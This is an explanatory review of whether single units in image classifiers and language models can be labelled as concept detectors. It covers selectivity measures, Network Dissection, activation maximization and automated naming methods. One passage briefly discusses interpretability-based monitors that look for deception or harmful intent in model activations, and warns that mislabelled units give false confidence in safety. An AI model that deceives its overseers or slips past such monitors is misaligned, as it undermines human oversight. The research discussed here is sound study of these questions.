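# Can single neurons in deep networks be labelled as concept detectors?

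## What it means to call a unit a face detector

In research on artificial neural networks, a "concept detector" is a single unit that a researcher or a program has labelled with a word or phrase for what it seems to respond to. Published examples include face detectors, lamp detectors and curve detectors. Researchers have labelled units in this way for more than a decade, but they disagree about how much a label implies and how often it is correct. Neurophysiologists had much the same argument earlier about single cells in the brain.

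### Units, layers and channels

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns the name of what it shows. AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that appears throughout the work on labels, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, including tiger sharks. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that image, which becomes an input to the next layer. One common rule, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Feucht and Bau (2024) give a small example in *Neuron Interpretation*. With inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is also the activation. With the same inputs, another unit has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is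 about −3.02 and its activation is zero.

AlexNet's early layers are convolutional. Each unit in them takes its input from a small patch of the image and shares its weights with units that cover other patches. The shared weights are called a filter, and the units that apply the same filter form a channel. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a first layer with 96 filters, each 11 pixels square and applied at every fourth pixel. One channel might hold the responses to a slanting edge at every position in the image. The fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels. After it come two layers of 4,096 units each, in which every unit has its own weights and takes input from the whole previous layer, and then 1,000 output units.

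Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call a whole channel a "neuron", while others use the word for only one position in it. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* follows the narrower usage and likens each position to a biological neuron or a small group of them. A single "face neuron" in the broader sense may therefore be hundreds of neurons in the narrower sense.

The designers named the output units before training began. One of the 1,000 is the tiger shark unit, and training adjusts the weights until photographs of tiger sharks raise its score above the others. Training also adjusts the weights of the 8,192 units in the two layers before the output layer to reduce the classifier's errors, but nobody specifies what any of those units should respond to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns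 and not what it learns. A hidden unit therefore has no name until someone studies it and supplies one.

Naming units helps researchers interpret the weights between them. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (convolutional neural networks) compares studying a network to reverse engineering a computer program. The weights are the program, but a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.8 between two unidentified units. If one unit responds to wheels and the other to cars, the same weight begins to look like part of the network's reasoning about cars. Researchers therefore have to understand the units first, and a mistake about a unit undermines every later interpretation that relies on it.

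### Grandmother cells and population codes

The word "detector" came to this field from neuroscience, along with "neuron" and "selectivity". According to Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, Horace Barlow described cells in the frog's retina as "bug detectors" in 1953. The most famous related term, "grandmother cell", began as a joke. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT about a fictional neurosurgeon who had found some 18,000 brain cells that responded only to a mother, whether she was alive, stuffed, upside down or drawn in caricature. The surgeon removed all of these cells from the brain of Philip Roth's character Portnoy, who could then no longer remember his own mother but still understood what a mother was. In the story, the surgeon went on to study grandmother cells.

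A grandmother cell is a hypothetical cell that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful thing. A brain could have many cells for the same grandmother, all with identical responses, so losing one or two would do no harm.

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already seriously proposed something similar, though Lettvin did not know it. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of visual processing respond to increasingly complex patterns. In a 1967 book, Konorski extended this progression and predicted single cells for faces, hands, facial expressions and places. He called them gnostic units and expected them to be grouped in separate "gnostic fields", so that damage to one field would destroy the ability to recognise one kind of thing. Within a few years, Gross's laboratory reported cells in the monkey brain that fired selectively to faces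 and hands.

Gross treats gnostic units and grandmother cells as virtually the same idea. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, distinguishes them, arguing that several different mechanisms can produce a cell with a narrow response and that a single name hides the differences. Barwich also complains that nobody settled what a grandmother cell was supposed to do. It might respond to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general, and to the sight of her alone or also to her voice and the smell of her house. The term "face detector" is similarly imprecise.

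The rival idea is the population code, in which the joint activity of many cells carries the information. In Gross's illustration, one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair and a third to several old women, and only the pattern across all of them identifies a particular grandmother. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* describes a version in which each cell stands for an archetypal face and responds according to how closely the face in view resembles it. A population code can distinguish more faces with the same number of cells. Ten cells that each stand for one face can distinguish ten faces, whereas ten cells that are either on or off can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. In 1972 Barlow proposed an intermediate position, in which a small number of "cardinal" cells represent each percept.

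Gross classes the grandmother cell as a case of "labelled line" coding, in which a cell's activity stands for a particular thing because of the cell's connections. On that view, a record of which pictures excite a cell is not enough to establish what it stands for, and the same may be true of a network unit.

### Four claims in one name

In a hypothetical example, a researcher shows an image classifier 1,000 photographs, with 100 of faces, 100 of clocks and 800 of other things such as trees, cars and furniture. The mean activation of hidden unit 41 is 6 for the faces and 1 for everything else, so the researcher labels the unit a "face detector".

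The most modest meaning of "face detector" is that the unit responds more to faces than to other things. The two means show this for these photographs, but they don't show how the unit responds to individual pictures. Some of the 900 images with a mean response of 1 could still have produced very strong responses.

Suppose unit 41 responds to clocks as strongly as to faces. Each of the 100 clock photographs drives it to 6, and each of the other 800 non-face photographs leaves it at 0.375. The mean over all the non-faces is still (100 × 6 + 800 × 0.375) / 900 = 1. The response claim is as true as before, but the exclusivity claim, that the unit responds to faces and to little else, is false. *Curve Detectors*, an article on units that respond to curved lines, treats exclusivity separately under the heading of "purity" and argues that its units have no meaningful second function. If the collection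 had contained no clocks, the researcher would have missed unit 41's response to them. Evidence for exclusivity is always provisional, because the claim also covers everything the researcher did not show the unit.

Now suppose the clocks don't activate the unit, so that among these 1,000 photographs only faces do. The unit is responding to an arrangement of dark spots on a pale oval, which only faces have in this collection. The label passes the exclusivity test on the available pictures but fails as a category claim, which is the claim that the unit responds to faces themselves and not to visual features that often go with them. Unusual pictures would reveal the difference, since the unit might respond to a coconut with its three dark pores but not to a face in profile.

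The claim that a unit detects the category "face", and not just certain visual features, is best treated as a matter of degree, because a network receives only pixels and every response to a face must be a response to visual features of some sort. A unit comes closer to meeting the claim the more reliably its activation tracks the presence of a face across changes in angle, lighting and style, and the less it responds to the usual features when no face is present. Lettvin's surgeon set a very high standard with a cell that responded to a mother even in caricature or from behind.

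Even if unit 41 meets that standard, the use claim can still fail. That claim says the rest of the network uses the unit's activation as a sign of a face, so it depends on the weights that lead out of the unit. If they are all zero, the classifier's answers would be the same without the unit. Non-zero weights do not guarantee an influence either. Suppose unit 41 sits in the last hidden layer and has the same weight into each of the 1,000 output units. The classifier turns its output scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. When unit 41 adds the same amount *c* to every score, it multiplies each term and the total by *e*ᶜ, so the probabilities stay the same and the unit has no effect on any answer.

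Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, make the same distinction between information a model encodes and information it uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that a unit can matter to a result without anyone knowing what it contributes. If switching off unit 41 made the classifier worse at recognising bow ties, the unit might have been signalling faces, collars or indoor light.

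A unit can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the one before it. Unit 41, described earlier, responds with 6 to faces and to clocks. If a neighbouring unit, 42, responds with 6 to faces and to dogs, a unit in the next layer can add the two activations and subtract 8. A face then gives 6 + 6 − 8 = 4, while a clock or a dog gives 6 − 8 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The later unit responds only to faces, and it could not do so without unit 41, even though unit 41 fails the exclusivity test. Units 41 and 42 together form a population code for faces. The label "face detector" fits the later unit, but applied to unit 41 it leaves out half of what that unit responds to.

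It is harder to say whether unit 41's response to a clock is an error. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a pattern of activations counts as a representation only if it carries information about something, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent. If unit 41 is a face detector, its response to a clock would be a misrepresentation. But one could equally say that the unit correctly detects both faces and clocks, and that the label is wrong. How later layers use the activation can help decide between these descriptions. Some critics go further and hold that such labels are always the observer's interpretation.

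### The selectivity index, precision and recall

Researchers quantify such labels with a few simple measures. One is the selectivity index, (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the mean response to the named category and *b* is the mean response to everything else tested. For unit 41, the index is (6 − 1)/(6 + 1) = 0.71. It is 0 when the two means are equal, and (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or one third, when the mean response to faces is twice as strong.

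The formula comes from work on brain cells, where *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* measures both responses relative to the cell's baseline. A response below baseline would push the result outside the range from −1 to 1, so the paper sets the index to 1 when faces raise a cell's activity and other objects lower it, and to −1 in the opposite case. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* applies the index to network units and counts a unit as face-selective if its index is above one third.

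*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* uses the name "face selectivity index" for a different formula, the difference between the means divided by a pooled standard deviation, which accounts for how widely the responses vary. With means of 6 and 1, this index is 5 if both sets of responses have a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 if both have a standard deviation of 5. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* uses both formulas and calls the second one *d*′.

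Precision and recall count individual images. The researcher picks a threshold and treats every image above it as one that the unit has detected. Precision is the share of those images that belong to the named category:

precision = faces above the threshold / all images above the threshold

Recall is the share of the category that the unit catches:

recall = faces above the threshold / all faces shown

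Raising the threshold never increases recall and usually increases precision. The table gives three versions of unit 41, each with means of 6 and 1 and a threshold of 4.

| Activations of unit 41 | Index | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for every face, 1 for everything else | 0.71 | 100/100 = 1.00 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
| 6 for every face and every clock, 0.375 for the rest | 0.71 | 100/200 = 0.50 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
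| 30 for 20 faces in profile, 0 for the other 80 faces, 1 for everything else | 0.71 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/100 = 0.20 |

The index does not distinguish between these units. Another weakness is that a unit that responds only to faces scores a perfect 1, even if its mean response to them is only 0.01. Precision reveals the responses to clocks. The low recall in the last row suggests that "profile detector" would be a better name for that unit.

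As Huang and colleagues state the full requirement, a unit must activate on "all and only" the inputs that fit its label. Recall tests the "all" part and precision tests the "only" part. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) argues that most work on labels checks whether the labelled concept activates the unit but neglects what else activates it.

Some papers swap the meanings of "precision" and "recall". Gale and colleagues use "precision" as above, treating the unit's activation as a prediction that a face is present. Huang and colleagues instead treat the label as a prediction of whether the unit will be active, so their "precision" is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, which is recall in the sense used here. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also swaps the terms, defining "recall" as the share of highly activating inputs that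 fit the label.

These measures do not test the use claim, because they record only the unit's own activation. How well they test the category claim depends on the pictures. If a unit responds to spots on an oval, a collection without coconuts or faces in profile will not distinguish it from a face detector.

### Why the accuracy of a label matters

People hope to inspect or correct AI systems partly by reading and changing their internals. Barez and colleagues describe monitors that check a model's activations for signs of deception or harmful intent, and edits that remove a piece of dangerous or false knowledge. Both methods depend on knowing what the activations represent, and the four claims matter to them in different ways.

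If an alarm were wired to the second unit 41 in the table, half its alerts would be false on the same mix of images. An alarm wired to the third would miss four faces in five. A unit that fails the category claim could pass every laboratory check and then fail on the unfamiliar inputs that a monitor is meant to catch. The use claim isn't needed for monitoring, because a reliable signal is useful even if the model ignores it. It is needed for editing, because changing a unit that later layers ignore will not change the model's behaviour, as Huang and colleagues warn. Switching off a unit that also responds to clocks may damage the model's recognition of clocks. Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence, where a team mistakes a readable label for the model's own working and declares the system safe because of it.

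## How units are given names

To name a hidden unit, a researcher finds the inputs that activate it strongly, and then a person or a program chooses a word to describe those inputs. The table lists the main ways of doing this.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what chooses the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a unit | A category and a set of test images | The unit that best separates the category from the rest | The researcher, in advance |
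| Reading top-activating images | A collection of images | The images that give the unit its highest activations | A person who looks at them |
| Activation maximization | The network's weights | A synthetic image that drives the unit strongly | A person who looks at it |
| Matching against labelled regions | Images in which people have outlined and named things | The best-matching name and an overlap score | A formula, from a fixed list |
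| Description by a trained model | Top-activating image regions | A short phrase | A model trained on people's phrases |
| Description with contrasting images | Top-activating images, plus similar images that barely activate the unit | A word or short phrase | A model proposes and a formula picks |

### Choosing the word first

In the best-known early case, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) chose the name first and then looked for a unit to fit it. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its own input, so the training used no labels. They wanted to know whether something like a grandmother cell for faces could develop without labelled examples.

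"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" searched for a face unit using 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest other objects. For each unit, it tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest activation and measured how often the rule "above the threshold means face" was correct. It kept the best threshold for each unit and then the best unit in the network. That unit was correct on 81.7% of the images, whereas answering "no face" every time would be correct on 64.8%. The same search, on test sets with the same share of positive images, found a cat-face unit with 74.8% accuracy and a human-body unit with 76.7%.

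Picking the best of a very large number of units overstates how good that unit is, especially when the same images are used to pick and score it. The comparisons by Le and colleagues are therefore more informative than the headline figure. They ran the same search over 100,000 simple templates, each a random image patch, and the best reached 74.0% on faces. The best unit in the network before training reached 67.0%. Training clearly added something, but a well-chosen template already achieves more than half of the face unit's improvement over guessing. When the researchers removed the frames with detectable faces and trained again, the best unit fell to 72.5%, which suggests that the face unit resulted from the faces in the videos.

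An accuracy of 81.7% leaves about 6,800 wrong answers, or roughly one for every two faces in the test set. The figure doesn't separate missed faces from false alarms, so it gives neither precision nor recall. It is good evidence for the response claim but weak evidence for the exclusivity claim. The team also shifted, resized and rotated ten faces and found that the unit still responded to them, which is some further evidence for the category claim.

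### Reading the top-activating images

Researchers usually start by choosing a unit. They then run a collection of images through the network, sort the images by the unit's activation, and look for something the top dozen or so have in common.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, reported a face unit (strictly, a whole channel) in a classifier that had no face category. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the object shown, and many of the photographs also include people. Responding to faces could still help it, since a face makes some of the categories more likely. The researchers found the unit with software that displayed a layer's activations while a person moved in front of a webcam, next to the images that activated each channel most. They based the label on what they saw,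 not on a score like the one for the YouTube unit.

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, a 2015 paper by Bolei Zhou and colleagues, introduced a procedure for inspecting the images that activate a channel most strongly. The network sorted photographs by type of place, such as kitchen or coast. Crowd workers recognised particular objects in the top-activating images and named one channel "table lamp", although the network's training labels named only places.

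*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the 2017 follow-up by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, explains how people named the channels and scores the names. For each channel, three people looked at the image patches that activated it most, wrote a short phrase and said how confident they were. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one given with the most confidence if all three differed. Other people then judged whether the phrase was valid. In an AlexNet trained on places, 194 of the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer passed this check, as did 57 of the 96 in the first. A further group judged the phrases that had passed and approved 91% of those in the fifth layer and 82% in the first.

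These judges saw only top-activating patches, the same kind of evidence the phrases were based on. Their approval shows that the patches look alike to people and that the phrase describes them. It is little evidence that the channel responds only to such images, because other sorts of image may also activate it without appearing among the top patches.

### Generating an image for the unit

Photographs also make it hard to separate features that occur together. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear on dogs' faces, so a set of dog photographs won't show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. Activation maximization is meant to solve this by generating an image that contains only what drives the unit.

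The procedure usually starts from random noise. A program calculates, for each pixel, how the unit's activation would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. It adjusts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Some limit is necessary, because otherwise the program could simply turn up the contrast. Le and colleagues used this version to check their face unit:

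*x*\* = the image *x* that maximises *f*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = 1

Here *f*(*x*) is the unit's activation, and ‖*x*‖ is the length of the image treated as a list of numbers. For the small unit from the previous section, with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, activation rises fastest in the direction of the weights. The best input of length 1 is therefore the list of weights divided by its length, or about (0.32, −0.02, 0.95). That input gives an activation of 1.07, compared with 0.89 for the input (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) rescaled to length 1. In a deep network the best direction changes as the image changes, and the process can stop at an image that activates the unit more than similar images do, even if a very different image would activate it more.

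*Feature Visualization* (2017) popularised the method of generating an image that excites a unit, applying a refined version to every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Without refinements, the image tends to be a noisy pattern that excites the unit but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image slightly while generating it, or penalise unnatural images. This makes the pictures easier to read, but they then depend partly on the researcher's settings.

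The output is an image, and a person has to name it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that this naming is reliable. Different starting images and settings can produce very different pictures for the same unit. In one published case, three runs gave what look like cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. The pictures are also strange and ambiguous, so viewers can see in them things they already have words for. If a unit responds to a texture that has no name, viewers may well overlook the texture and name something else.

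### Whether the images help people predict a unit's response

Such doubts can be tested. Someone who understands from example images what activates a unit should be able to predict which new images will activate it.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a channel, then asked them which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with natural photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. They also answered faster and with more confidence when the reference images were natural.

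Natural photographs might do better here because the new images were also natural photographs. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task, which tested whether people could tell which part of a picture matters. Synthetic images are supposed to show this best. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different place, filled with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. Each participant saw nine reference images of one kind, or none.

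| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Two of the researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Synthetic and natural mixed | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

People did fairly well without any reference images, presumably because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as the accuracy of people's predictions with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure, the synthetic images scored 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07, which was no better than ordinary photographs. The results did not show the supposed advantage of activation maximization, that it separates the eye from the face.

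Both experiments used the GoogLeNet family of networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the simpler task with whole photographs to nine networks and 767 units, with more than 1,900 participants. People saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images, then chose between two new ones. With natural references, they were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did worse with synthetic references for every network that had them. The two vision transformers, a newer type of network, had none because there was no generally accepted way to generate them. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old.

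The 80% accuracy depended on an easy choice of new images, which the researchers took from the very top and bottom of the unit's range. They repeated the test for two networks with less extreme images, beginning at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, even though an image at that percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the collection does. With synthetic references and harder images, people's accuracy was close to chance. The units that people predicted best in the easy test did not reliably stay predictable in the harder one.

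A name based on the top dozen images may therefore describe them perfectly and still fail for images that activate the unit strongly, but less strongly than those. The participants never saw a name, so the experiments test the impression on which a person would base a name rather than any particular name.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. For each new image, the program calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating reference images and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The program chooses correctly if this difference is larger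 for the new image that activates the unit, and its confidence depends on the size of the gap between the two images' results. A unit's score is the average confidence in the right answer over 20 such tasks.

The program's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80 across units, where the limited number of human answers per unit capped the possible correlation at about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to predict which units in two networks would be easiest and hardest for people, and tests on 236 new people matched the predictions. When they applied the program to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, the network averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. A high score means that a unit's top-activating images visibly belong together, but it doesn't provide a word for what they share.

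### Choosing a name by formula: Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues named units without leaving the choice of word to the person looking at the images. Their method needs images whose contents people have already labelled pixel by pixel. The researchers merged several existing data sets into one called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

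The program works on one channel at a time and runs as follows:

1. It shows the network every image in the collection and records the channel's activation at every position.
2. It sets a threshold so that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed it.
3. It enlarges each map of activations to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold.
4. It compares the marked regions with the regions that people labelled with each concept, and calculates an overlap score for the whole collection.
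5. It gives the channel the name of the best-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = pixels in both the marked and the labelled regions / pixels in either of them

Suppose a channel's marked regions cover 240 pixels, the regions labelled "lamp" cover 800, and 40 pixels are in both. Together they cover 240 + 800 − 40 = 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is 40/1,000 = 0.04, exactly the threshold. One more shared pixel raises the IoU to 41/999, and the channel is then named "lamp" if no other concept scores higher. Only 41 of the 240 marked pixels, or 17%, lie on a lamp, and they make up 5% of the lamp pixels.

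Freiesleben calls this threshold surprisingly low and notes that the paper doesn't justify it. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues show reach an IoU of only about 0.3. But the 0.5% limit on marked positions softens this criticism in two ways. First, if those positions fell at random, the IoU would be about 0.005 at most, so 0.04 is at least eight times what chance would give on average. Second, the limit holds scores down. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, a channel whose marked region lay entirely inside the labelled regions would score only 0.5/5 = 0.1. A low IoU is therefore compatible with high precision, but it is equally compatible with the lamp channel above, and a reader can't tell from the name alone which case applies.

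Bau and colleagues respond to the worry about the threshold by saying that changing it does not alter which networks have more detectors than others. This is a good defence of using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't show whether a particular channel deserves its name. In GoogLeNet, one channel labelled "dog" responds to both dogs and horses, and one labelled "airplane" responds to both jets and white ellipsoids.

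Freiesleben also collects figures on coverage. Even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of the units pass the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match a unit. Up to 37 units share the name "airplane". The first two figures are hard to reconcile. A quarter of 1,197 concepts is about 300, and Freiesleben adds that most concepts match many units, so well over 300 of the layer's roughly 2,000 units should pass. The "small fraction" may come from the usual way of presenting results. Zhou and colleagues divide the number of distinct concepts by the number of units, which counts 37 airplane units only once. The finding that units share names is more secure, and it means that "the airplane unit" is often the wrong expression.

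To see whether the names made sense to people, the researchers mixed them with phrases people had written for the same places network and hid the source of each. Judges looked at 15 top-activating images per channel. In the fifth layer they approved 71% of the program's names and 91% of the human phrases, and in the first layer 37% and 82%. Some disagreements were about the level of description. People wrote "windows" for a channel the program called "chequered", and "horizontal lines" for one it called "crosswalk". In each case both names fit the top images but refer to quite different categories.

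The method also produced evidence on whether single channels are worth naming. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that later layers could undo exactly. The mixtures contained the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. An earlier study, by contrast, had found single units no more meaningful than random combinations of units. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above, however, the classifier worked about as well with the mixtures (51.7% accuracy) as with the original channels (51.9%).

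A unit that responds to something missing from the list of concepts can't get the right name and may get a wrong one. One response is to use a longer list, as Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) did in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, which drew names from about 2 million Wikipedia categories. For each of the 64 units in one layer, a program looked for a category that included the images with high activations and excluded those with low ones. The researchers then tested each name as a hypothesis on new images from a web search.

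The names fitted at least 96% of the original images, but only 20 names passed the new test. The name "plank, casserole" fitted 99.8% of the original images, yet under 4% of the new pictures of planks and casseroles activated its unit strongly. With so many categories to choose from, the program can nearly always find one that fits by chance. A name passed if at least 80% of its new images activated the unit strongly, even if other images did too. The unit named "cross_walk" responded strongly to 88.7% of the crosswalk images and 28.9% of the others. The unit named "building" responded strongly to 89.0% of the building images and 72.3% of the others.

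### Descriptions in free text

A list of single words cannot express "grass, but only near animals". Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built MILAN, a program that writes such phrases. They collected the 15 images that most activated each of some 20,000 units in seven networks, and marked the active regions. Three people per unit described what the regions had in common. The researchers used the resulting 60,000 descriptions to train two models. One estimates how likely a person is to write a description *d* on seeing a set of regions *E*, and the other estimates how likely a person is to write *d* regardless of the unit.

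For a new unit, MILAN generates 50 candidate descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*)

The subtraction favours specific phrases over ones that would suit almost anything. Suppose people would describe a certain set of regions as "animals" with probability 0.10 and as "grass around animals" with probability 0.08. On the first term alone, "animals" scores higher. But if people write "animals" for 5% of all units and "grass around animals" for only 0.01%, the full scores are −1.70 and −0.68, so the more specific phrase is chosen.

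Hernandez and colleagues compared the descriptions from MILAN and Network Dissection with descriptions written by people, using a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks that it had not seen in training, and Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. The comparison favours MILAN somewhat, since Network Dissection's one-word names can hardly resemble full phrases. The people also looked at the same 15 images as MILAN, so if the images mislead people, a program that imitates them well will repeat the mistake. MILAN also makes mistakes of its own, such as leaving the cupcakes out of its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, and describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

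Looking only at top-activating images can produce the wrong name when two things tend to appear together. If a unit responds to cartons and the collection has many photographs of cats in cartons, both a person and a program are likely to name the unit "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rules this out by adding, for each top-activating image, the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. In the example, that would be a cat without a carton.

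These contrasting images come in twice. A vision-language model, which takes in images and writes text, sees a grid of top-activating images and a grid of contrasting ones. It proposes names for what only the activating images contain. A formula then picks the best name from these proposals and a standard word list. It relies on a model that turns both images and words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture of a cat and the word "cat" end up pointing in similar directions. If *p* is the embedding of an activating image and *n* that of its contrasting image, both of length 1, the formula uses

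*v* = *p* − γ (*p* · *n*) *n*

where *p* · *n* measures how far the two embeddings agree and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. Take a simplified case with two directions, one for "carton" and one for "cat". A photograph of a cat in a carton might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), which is closer to "cat". The contrasting photograph of a cat alone is (0, 1), and the two agree to the extent of 0.8. With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), and the unit gets the name "carton". The program averages such results over 30 pairs of images, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the name whose embedding fits best.

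The formula extends the method in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which used only activating images. Bouanani and colleagues tested the names by having an image generator draw pictures of each one and measuring how strongly the pictures activated the unit, as a share of its highest activation in the original collection. On average across four sets of units, the new method's score was, in relative terms, 14% higher than that of SemanticLens and 6% and 11% higher than those of two other methods. For units in the ResNet-50 classifier, the average share rose from 28% with SemanticLens to 34% with the new method and the same word list. It reached 41%, still less than half, when the list also included names proposed with the help of contrasting images.

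The gain was smaller on tests that also consider other images. One test measured how well a unit's activation separates pictures of the named thing from random photographs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new method scored 0.87 with the standard list and SemanticLens scored 0.81, but one of the other methods also reached 0.87. That method also did best on a test of how closely a unit's activation follows the presence of the named thing across ordinary photographs. The new method seems best at naming what activates a unit most strongly, which is only part of what a label is meant to describe.

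Removing shared content can also go too far. Several methods named one unit "elephant". Its contrasting images showed other animals in the same surroundings, so the formula removed most of the animal content and produced "elephant tree", a plant. At half strength (γ = 0.5), it produced "African elephant". On medical images of skin, where activating and contrasting images were nearly identical, the full-strength formula did worse than SemanticLens with the standard list of diagnoses. The half-strength version gave the best result overall when the list also included names proposed from contrasting images.

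Language models now name the internal features of other language models in much the same way, using passages of text instead of images. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one model writes a description from examples of what activates a feature, and a scoring step then tests how well the description predicts the feature's activity. OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 with GPT-4, and a later system from the research group EleutherAI cut the cost by a factor of about 150. However, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in public evaluation data that can raise a description's score for reasons unrelated to its content, and proposes checks to remove them. Without such checks, a high score may partly reflect the test's design.

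## Whether a named unit can pick out its category

If a unit is a butterfly detector, its activation should be above some threshold for photographs of butterflies and below it for all others. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives this as a common practical criterion, under which a unit represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. This tests the response and exclusivity claims together, because a unit that stays inactive for many butterflies, or responds to many other things, will classify badly. In 2020 Gale and colleagues applied the test to AlexNet, including units that earlier criteria would have counted as object detectors, and concluded that the network's hidden layers contained no such detectors.

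### Several measures of the same units

Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, but they had used different measures on different networks, and either difference could explain the conflict. Gale and colleagues therefore compared the measures on the same units. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then analysed 233 of the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 units in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7).

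| Measure | How it works | What a perfect result means |
|---|---|---|
| Precision over the top 60 | Find the most common category among the 60 top-activating images and take its share of them | All 60 images belong to one category |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | Calculate the selectivity index for the category with the highest mean activation | The unit is inactive for everything outside that category |
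| Localist selectivity | Check whether every image of a category activates the unit more than every other image does | The unit separates the category completely |
| Recall at perfect precision | Take the share of the category's images that rank above the first image from any other category | The same as localist selectivity |
| Maximum informedness | Calculate recall + specificity − 1 for every category and threshold, and keep the highest value | Some threshold separates the category completely |

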